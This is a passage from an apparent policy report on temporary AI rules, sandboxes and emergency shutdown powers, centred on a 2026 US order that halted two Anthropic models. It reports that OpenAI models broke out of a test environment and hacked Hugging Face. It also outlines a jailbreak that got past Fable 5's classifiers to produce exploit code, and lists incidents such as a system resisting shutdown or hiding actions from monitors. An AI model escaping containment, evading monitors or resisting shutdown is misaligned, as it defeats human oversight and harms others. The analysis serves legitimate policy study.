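| Sunset clause | A date arrives | The rule ends |
| Review clause | A date arrives | The rule continues |
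| Sandbox | A firm's trial ends | The ordinary rules apply to the firm again |

### What happens when legislators do nothing

Legislatures often fail to agree, so it matters a great deal whether a rule expires or stays in force by default. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a divided legislature passes any bill on a subject before the deadline. A rule with a sunset clause then has at most a 30% chance of surviving, compared with at least 70% for the same rule with a review clause.

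Whether a law continues or expires by default also affects how many votes each side needs. In early 2020 the Trump administration cited Congress's 2002 authorisation of the Iraq war as legal grounds for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Congress voted to limit military action against Iran, by 55 to 45 in the Senate and 227 to 186 in the House, but Trump vetoed the resolution and its supporters lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that the same votes would have had a very different result if the authorisation had been about to expire. Trump would then have needed majorities in both chambers to keep it, and he did not have a majority in either.

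For AI, this suggests putting sunset clauses on exemptions and review clauses on restrictions that guard against irreversible harm. A company with an exemption will notice the expiry date and ask for a renewal, so an exemption that deserves to continue will have an advocate. The people a restriction protects are numerous and mostly not paying attention, so if it had a sunset clause, the few companies it binds would only have to stall its renewal until the date passed.

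Someone who puts resilience first could fairly reply that regulators seldom repeal a rule, so a restriction adopted on a false alarm might last for decades. One answer is to end the restriction when a specified event occurs instead of on a fixed date. Gangur (2025), in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, distinguishes such clauses from ordinary sunset clauses and sorts them mainly by how much legal certainty they leave. The stand-down condition in the hypothetical biology rule, which ends a restriction once novices fail even with the model's help, could serve as a conditional sunset. A trigger that loosens a rule in this way needs an indicator as reliable as one that tightens it.

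Hedgers may also have to accept an ordinary sunset clause to get a law passed at all. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, cite earlier research suggesting that bills with such clauses are more likely to pass. Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on what happens when the law is due to expire.

### Do expiry dates bring real reassessment?

In emergency and counterterrorism law, sunset clauses have usually led to renewal with little evaluation. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act with 16 sections due to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed the act several times after very little evaluation. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, describe this as typical and cite an international study that found that it is extremely rare for anti-terrorism laws to expire.

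They trace part of the problem to drafting. Many clauses require a vote but no inquiry first, so legislators can renew a law without learning whether it worked. Britain's Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in about four days in March 2020, had stronger provisions on paper. It expired after two years, ministers had to report every two months, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue. But Philip Norton, a constitutional scholar who wrote the study's foreword, observes that such debates get little time and that few members may attend them. He also warns that legislators may let weak provisions through at the start because they expect someone to check them later.

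Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses make matters worse. They lead doubtful legislators to vote for harsh laws, which then stay in force because they never get a meaningful review. Berman says the reviews fail because legislators wrongly expect the crisis atmosphere to have passed by the expiry date, and because they underestimate the president's influence over security policy. Both problems could apply to AI. If capabilities are still rising quickly when a restriction comes up for renewal, legislators won't have the calm period they had hoped for to reconsider it.

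Sunset clauses have a better record with routine rules. Since 2003 Australia has made most regulations expire after ten years unless officials remake them, and a review a decade later found the system effective overall. In the 1970s, American states began putting expiry dates on agencies. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the early reviews probably eliminated some agencies of little value, but agencies then learned how to survive a review and the process became routine.

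Cicero Institute's *New Research* summarises a study of American states from 1963 to 2022 by one of the institute's own researchers. The study associates sunsets for agencies with a rise of 27% to 60% in output per person, which is far too large to believe, since few economic policies achieve that much. Its more modest conclusion, that an expiry date makes a difference only if people believe the legislature might let the rule expire and the legislature has the staff to examine it, is plausible.

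### A surveillance power that finally lapsed

The United States has repeatedly tested that belief with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each person. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect the targets' communications with Americans, and the FBI can search the results for an American's messages without a warrant.

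Congress enacted the Section 702 surveillance power in 2008 with an automatic repeal date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that each renewal set a new expiry date and that Congress generally amended the law when renewing it. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, by CyberScoop's count, and wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into statute. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

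The effect on surveillance is harder to judge. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, reports that the FBI's searches about Americans fell 94% in three years, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the 2025 figure was up from 5,518 in 2024. But the FBI already had approval procedures before Congress made them law, so the 2024 renewal cannot explain the whole fall, and supporters and critics of the power disagree about what the figures show.

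The Section 702 surveillance power lapsed for the first time on 12 June 2026, the day after the House voted down an extension. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), the privacy group EPIC blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports another cause, which is that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The sunset clause thus tested whether Congress trusted the people in charge that month, which is reasonable for a surveillance power but doesn't assess whether the power works.

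Collection has still continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law lets existing court orders run until they expire, and that a court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, after which they will generally need an individual order for each target. Two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. By mid-November, members of both parties were trying to restore the power before the new Congress took office, possibly through the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate.

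A legislature that does give an AI restriction a sunset clause should copy this transition period. Keeping the duties in force for nine months after the clause takes effect would prevent an unrelated dispute from ending the protection overnight. The duties would have to cover new models as well as existing ones, because developers release several models in nine months and the newest is likely to be the most dangerous.

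### The AI Act's reviews and the price of flexibility

The EU mostly relies on review clauses. Nearly all of the eight major digital laws it adopted between 2022 and 2024 require the Commission to evaluate them, typically every three to five years. The AI Act has the most detailed timetable. The Commission must reassess the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, every year, and most other parts every four years. The Act lists new technology and new risks as grounds for proposing amendments. It also requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a method for judging risk that can be reused in each review.

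ChatGPT's release and December 2026 are roughly four years apart, so a law reviewed every four years could go unreviewed for the whole period in which general-purpose AI became an industry. The yearly reviews are more useful, but they cover only two lists.

Another weakness of Europe's reviews is that only the Commission can propose amending a rule, though national authorities will often be the first to notice that it isn't working. Most of the eight laws also don't say what evidence should lead to a change. The AI Act and the Chips Act, which subsidises semiconductor production, do set out indicators to inform a review, but these don't require any particular result. A legislature could combine triggers with reviews by making a review start early when, for example, the number of serious incidents passes a threshold. A false alarm would then matter less than if passing the threshold tightened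 the rule itself.

Revising rules more often weakens legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know what the law requires of them. The EU's Court of Justice holds that rules must allow those affected to know precisely what their obligations are. A company that starts a three-year project to build a diagnostic tool wants to know which rules will apply when it finishes. Under a trigger, the company knows what will change but not when, whereas a sunset or review clause sets a date when the rules may change without specifying the new rules.

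The EU limits legal uncertainty by restricting what officials may change. The Commission can update lists and technical details itself, but changing the definition of an AI system requires a new law. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* recommends extending this division by fixing fundamental rights and liability in statute while letting technical thresholds change. Companies would then at least know which rules might change. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordás, 2015) suggests that some temporary uncertainty may improve certainty in the long run, since a law that no longer fits society doesn't give people reliable guidance either.

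### The Digital Omnibus

In 2026 the EU had to choose between an uncertain and a fixed start date for the AI Act's duties on most high-risk systems. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one aim of postponing the duties was to give companies the standards and guidelines first.

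On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, the high-risk duties would start six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for AI built into products such as machinery. Without that confirmation, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. This resembled the "automatability trigger" discussed earlier, because it depended on whether firms were able to comply, not on how dangerous AI had become. It also set a final date for the public to get the protection, which the earlier proposal lacked.

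Parliament and the member states removed the conditional part. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the adopted text instead fixes the two dates that would have been the latest possible. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the text took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems.

The fixed dates may delay protection. If the Commission had been able to confirm on 1 December 2026 that the standards were ready, stand-alone systems would have come under the rules on 1 June 2027, six months earlier than they now will. But companies help write European standards, and under the proposal each month they spent arguing over a standard would have postponed their own duties by a month, up to the final date. Fixed dates remove that incentive to delay and let everyone plan.

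Deadlines set in law hold only as long as legislators are willing to keep them. Companies that prepared early for August 2026 now have reason to wait and see whether December 2027 will move too. But the Omnibus also added new prohibitions and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* notes that it left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

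### How a sandbox works

A sandbox is one way to produce the evidence that reviews depend on. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known one in 2016 for new financial products. A firm applies and must show that its product is new, would benefit consumers and needs the sandbox. If the FCA accepts it, the two agree on a test, usually of about six months, with a limited number of customers and safeguards such as compensation if something goes wrong. The FCA may give the firm a restricted licence, waive a rule or promise not to take enforcement action over agreed conduct. *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordás, 2021) notes that a regulator may instead give a firm bespoke guidance without relaxing any rule. The firm reports its results during the test, and afterwards it applies for a full licence, changes the product or gives up. In the first two rounds, the FCA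 received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test their products.

In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, the economists Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche found that firms that entered the sandbox raised 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The FCA may have picked the most promising firms, which investors would have backed anyway. To account for this, the economists compared firms that entered in early groups with firms that entered later. The results were similar, which makes it more likely that the sandbox itself helped.

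But investors' willingness to fund these firms doesn't show that customers were safe or that the relaxed rules were better than the ordinary ones. Investors may have taken admission as a mark of official approval. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds that poor design often limits what regulators can learn from such trials. If a regulator chooses the firms, gives each one different help and has no comparison group, it can't tell whether a good result came from the changed rule, the extra attention or the quality of the firm.

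### AI sandboxes in Europe and America

The AI Act requires every EU country to provide at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, and governments asked for more time during the Omnibus negotiations, so there are few results so far. European sandboxes also relax the rules less than their name suggests. A company that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for any harm it causes. On leaving, it receives a report it can use as evidence that its product complies. National authorities must report on their sandboxes every year, which could feed into the Commission's reviews. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) describes sandboxes as part of a broader change in which European regulators are supposed to learn from what companies do as well as enforce rules on them.

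Utah has gone further by letting its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, sign agreements that reduce a company's penalties or suspend a state rule for up to a year, with one extension of a year. In January 2026 the state announced a trial with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI would renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

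This is a good use of a sandbox because doctors can tell whether a renewal was correct, a mistake usually affects one patient, and the state can stop the trial. Still, if the AI made a serious mistake in 1.2% of renewals, there would be a 5% chance that doctors saw none in the first 250. At that rate it would make 1,200 serious mistakes in 100,000 renewals, so the state should keep checking a sample after the first stage.

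Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. Under the bill as introduced, a company could ask for a federal rule to be waived or modified for its AI product. The agency responsible for the rule would assess the request, but the company could appeal a refusal to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in all.

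### Why sandboxes say little about frontier models

A sandbox limits the harm from a failure by keeping the trial small. That suits a chatbot for patients or a tool for assessing loans, where the danger comes from how the product performs for ordinary users. The most serious dangers of frontier models come from people who would never apply to join the trial. A thousand cooperative customers could use a model for a year without incident, and the regulator still wouldn't know whether it could coach a terrorist through making a virus. Limiting the number of customers also doesn't limit the model's abilities, so anyone who stole its parameters during the trial would have the whole model.

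Sandboxes also miss harms that start before a company has a product to enter in the sandbox, such as when AI research speeds up inside the company. Capability evaluations and access to company records are better suited to those dangers.

A sandbox could still help regulators estimate how much a safeguard hinders legitimate users, which they need to know when choosing a threshold. For example, a regulator could let a group of vetted biologists use a model without its filters on hazardous questions, give a similar group the filtered version, and compare how much useful work each group completed. The comparison would show how much legitimate work a false alarm would prevent, but not how likely a real alarm is.

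### Can a waiver become a permanent favour?

The case for waivers is that some rules no longer suit the technology. Nay and Paredes, in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, argue that regulators can protect consumers and investors without insisting on specific requirements that predate AI agents. Both work for Norm Ai, which sells AI for regulatory compliance, and Paredes formerly served on the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They have a point about old rules, since requiring a human to sign each form may protect nobody if the human never reads the forms.

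Critics of sandboxes object that a waiver gives one company an advantage over competitors that still have to comply. The company will lobby to keep the waiver, and the officials who granted it will want their experiment to look successful, so renewal is likely to become routine, as it did for the Patriot Act. Larger firms may need the advantage least but be more likely to get it, because they can better afford lawyers to apply.

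The objection is much stronger against Cruz's bill than against Utah's programme. Ten years is a very long trial for AI. A waiver granted in December 2016 would be ending now, and would predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The appeal to the White House would also let political officials overrule the agency that knows the rule best. The bill rightly has the White House tell Congress which waived rules Congress should change permanently, but the company would keep its waiver while Congress decides.

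Favouritism would be easier to spot if the regulator published every waiver with its results and admitted several competing firms at once. A legislature could remove most of the incentive by forbidding repeated renewals. When the trial ended, the regulator would then have to either relax the rule for every firm or apply it to the participants again.

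## When should a government be able to halt a model in an emergency?

An emergency power is meant for a danger that appears after release and can't wait for the ordinary procedure. Reviews and sandboxes take months, and a trigger works only for a danger that someone foresaw. The US government first used an emergency power against a frontier model in June 2026, under a law that Congress wrote for other purposes.

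On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block hacking requests. American and British government testers had helped attack those safeguards before the launch. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said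 the government knew about the planned release and didn't object.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to the reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

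The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to get the company to withdraw Fable. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which follows a Politico report, puts the effort at around 24 hours. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details.

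In the formal letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Both models were off by about 10 p.m.

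Many of the people who lost access had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm to its business "existential".

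### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Besides the new classifier, the conditions included three commitments in Lutnick's letter, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*: Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter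 contains no criteria for reimposing them and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane isn't a neutral source, because the law firm represented Legion against the government, but its description of the letter matches the press reports.

### Security measure or punishment?

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports the administration's account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that the order was a reluctant last resort. Another official told Axios that rival models posed no comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

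Officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. This worry about access could explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards would not explain.

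Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

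Anthropic wanted its product back, but outsiders can repeat a test of other companies' models fairly easily. The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the findings of the government's own testers weaken its main argument.

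Critics suspect that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. A judge later called the Pentagon's measures illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. But the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests a general alarm about hacking rather than a feud with Anthropic, although the request to OpenAI was not backed by criminal penalties as the order to Anthropic was.

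The public evidence doesn't establish the motive. The motive would matter much less if the government had published a standard beforehand, because anyone with access to Fable could then have checked whether it met the standard.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which Kessler heads, can use such a letter to tell a company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The bureau has regularly used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

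That breadth creates the first legal difficulty. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick didn't say what such use Fable or Mythos enabled, or why the restriction had to apply to Canadians.

It is also unclear whether anything was exported. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a release normally means handing over the technology itself. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Fable's users send text and get text back without seeing the model's parameters or code.

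The government could answer that foreigners who can use a model can copy much of its ability through distillation. The essay counters that the regulations don't count sharing a program's object code, the version that computers run, as a deemed export, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The mere possibility of distillation would then be a weak reason to treat every conversation with a model as a deemed export.

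Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal theory at least plausible. A law professor at the University of Minnesota, he considers three things the government might be controlling:

- The model's parameters clearly count as technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so this control would reach only the company's foreign employees, perhaps including people needed to repair the fault.
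- A dangerous answer might also count, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. This would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, which the two sides dispute.
- Remote use of the model is the most doubtful. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

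The Harvard Law Review essay objects to the second theory that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers.

No court has decided who is right. Legion sued on 23 June, 11 days after the models went offline. Anthropic did not join the suit, perhaps because it was negotiating with the department it would have sued. Legion dropped its case once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government can therefore try the same legal theory again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the voluntary testing scheme in President Trump's June executive order.

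### What an emergency law should specify

Rozenshtein wants Congress to write proper standards and a defined process. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, shows what was missing in June. The members asked him 12 questions, including what tests he had relied on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. A good emergency law would answer most of these questions in advance.

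One of the signatories, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran on 23 July. A week earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security could order such a company to restrict a system or shut it down, and a company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

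| What the law should specify | June order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | None stated | A finding that a listed type of incident has occurred |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, without review by other departments | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Scope | All use by any foreign national | Action "proportionate" to the incident |
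| Duration | "Until further notice" | No limit |
| Right to reply | Disputed talks before the order; no written reasons | Petition within 48 hours, answer due within five days |
| Court review | No route in the letter | Federal appeals court, if the company files within 60 days |
| Restart conditions | None at first | None |

The bill is much better than the June order on the first three items. It would also make companies prepare ways to suspend a single account or pattern of use, as well as the whole system. In June, Anthropic could obey a ban on foreigners only by cutting off everybody. A company under an order would have to warn its users where practicable, and preserve the model's parameters and records so that investigators could find out what went wrong.

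The right to reply is weaker than it looks, because the company automatically loses if the Secretary doesn't answer its petition within five days. The order stays in force while the Secretary considers the petition, which is reasonable in an emergency. But the bill sets no deadline for the court. Legion's case suggests that judges will rarely rule on a short shutdown in time to help, so a law should require a hearing within days.

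### How much evidence, and for how long?

A government can't wait for a long laboratory trial before issuing an emergency order, but it can require a quick comparison with other models. If models that anyone can already use will do the same thing, shutting one down protects very few people. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which would start from this comparison. It would also score how many kinds of attack a jailbreak helps with, how much skill it takes to turn the result into an attack, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score close to zero for added capability.

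If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each could say that halting its model would be pointless while the other stayed available, and the government would halt neither. The official should therefore compare a model with what would remain available if every company the law covers received the same order. A foreign rival could still make the shutdown futile, because an American order can't switch off a Chinese model.

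The evidence required should also depend on how long the shutdown lasts. In the earlier formula for the evidence threshold, *F* / (*F* + *M*), each extra day offline raises *F*, the harm from a false alarm. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model running would do 200 times as much harm as one day of needless shutdown, and that the company can fix the fault while the model is off.

| Length of shutdown | Probability of danger needed |
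|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 / 203, or about 1.5% |
| 18 days | 18 / 218, or about 8% |
| 90 days | 90 / 290, or about 31% |

With these invented costs, a credible report might justify switching a model off for three days, but not for three months. A law could allow a short halt on a credible report, and a longer one if government testers reproduced the problem and found it worse than what other models allow. Any halt beyond that would need a court's approval. The short halt could be automatic, like the first trading pause on a stock exchange.

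An emergency order should also expire by default, unlike the restrictions in the previous section. Only a legislature can renew those restrictions, but the official who issued an emergency order can renew it in an afternoon if the evidence supports it. Expiry is safe here as long as the law requires new evidence for each renewal.

Restart conditions should concern the danger that led to the order. Lutnick's three commitments did not, because cooperation on future models has little to do with whether Amazon's technique still worked on Fable. Testing the technique directly would have been quick. By Kaur's arithmetic, about 300 failed attempts in a row would have been good evidence that it now worked less than 1% of the time, and testers can run that many prompts in a few hours. They would also have to vary the wording, since a classifier can block one phrasing and miss another. If officials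 can add unrelated conditions, they can use a shutdown to extract concessions from a company that is losing money every day.

### Would the kill-switch bill have covered the real cases?

The bill lists four types of incident, all of which must happen outside structured testing. In the first, the system interferes with a lawful order to shut it down. In the second, it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. In the third, it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the fourth, people lose control of it, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

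The June jailbreak fits none of these. People had got Fable to do what they asked, researchers had found the problem by testing, and nobody had reported any damage. Lieu's bill would therefore not have authorised the order he and his colleagues had questioned a month earlier.

It is less clear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks. OpenAI could argue that this was structured testing, which the bill excludes. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, or simulated attack, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the models had left theirs. One of the models was also unreleased, while the bill defines a covered company by the systems it makes available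 to others. The sponsors should settle these points, because dangerous incidents are quite likely to begin in a test.

The list is too strict in some places and too loose in others. A model that could coach a novice through making a virus would qualify only after somebody had used it and at least ten people had died, unless it also misbehaved in another way on the list. A model that hid one trivial action from a monitor would qualify immediately, and the only protection against an overreaction would be the requirement that the response be proportionate, which the Secretary would interpret.

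The Secretary may act after finding that an incident has occurred but doesn't have to, so the bill creates a conditional power rather than a trigger. That discretion makes sense for a full shutdown, which could disrupt a hospital or power company that relies on the model. The bill tells the department to consider such disruption when it writes the detailed rules, and to consider requiring companies to be able to switch users to a backup or an earlier version.

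The SAFE AI Act draft and California's November recommendations both include emergency shutdowns. A draft bill from Anthropic would require the government to persuade a court before halting a model.

### The three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan had described what worried them about such powers a month before the June order. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give three marks of an extraordinary government intervention:

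1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that has happened.
2. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on its developer and ordinary users, although a criminal would be the one to misuse it.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government and relies on unilateral authority, such as an emergency declaration or executive order.

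These features are matters of degree, and an intervention need not have all three. The more it has, the stronger its justification must be, especially if a less restrictive measure would work. The June order was about as extraordinary as an intervention can be, because it was based on anticipated harm, it shut out paying customers and allied governments, and one department imposed it by private letter.

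Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of encryption to support their caution. The American government once used export controls to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If officials had kept control, they would have weakened the defences that now protect most people. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI models to have a similar effect, because defenders use those models to find and repair flaws. They also fear that each restriction will lead to the next, and ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance whether they would accept bans on open-weight models or mandatory approval for every release.

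Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who praises their work on the economy but disagrees with them about AI's dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) contrasts AI with earlier inventions, which did not improve themselves. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". By Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he also argues that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't know about beforehand. He thinks treating AI as abnormal compels the government to write "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

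Thompson has a good argument for precaution. If a new ability can surprise the people who built the model, waiting for a demonstrated harm means waiting until someone has been hurt. His argument also weakens the second mark, since only the developer can switch off a model it hosts, no matter who is to blame for the misuse. But it doesn't justify bypassing the normal process, because lawmakers can decide who may order a halt, how long it lasts and how a company can challenge it without knowing which dangerous abilities will appear.

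### Do powers defined in advance solve the problem?

An emergency power that Congress has debated and limited is more legitimate than one that an official improvises. It largely addresses the third mark, because the legislature has acted before the emergency. Passing a law beforehand isn't enough by itself, though. Lutnick also relied on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but the Congress that passed it had not decided when the government may switch off a chatbot. Legislators have to consent to this specific use of the power, under conditions that a court can enforce.

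Passing a law in advance does not address the first two marks unless the law is written to do so. The kill-switch bill avoids most precaution by requiring an incident, and it mostly puts the burden on a company whose own system has misbehaved. But requiring an incident leaves out the case that worries Thompson, a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet. Allowing short halts based on test results would cover that case, though it would make the law more precautionary. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably still object, but a three-day halt with published evidence is far less intrusive than an open-ended ban, and companies would know its terms before they released a model.

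The new law would also have to limit the Commerce Department's existing export-control power. The kill-switch bill doesn't stop the department from sending another "is informed" letter, and an official who can choose between two powers will be tempted to use the one with fewer conditions. Congress could avoid this by making the new procedure the only way to halt a model already on the American market, while leaving ordinary export controls on chips and model parameters in place.

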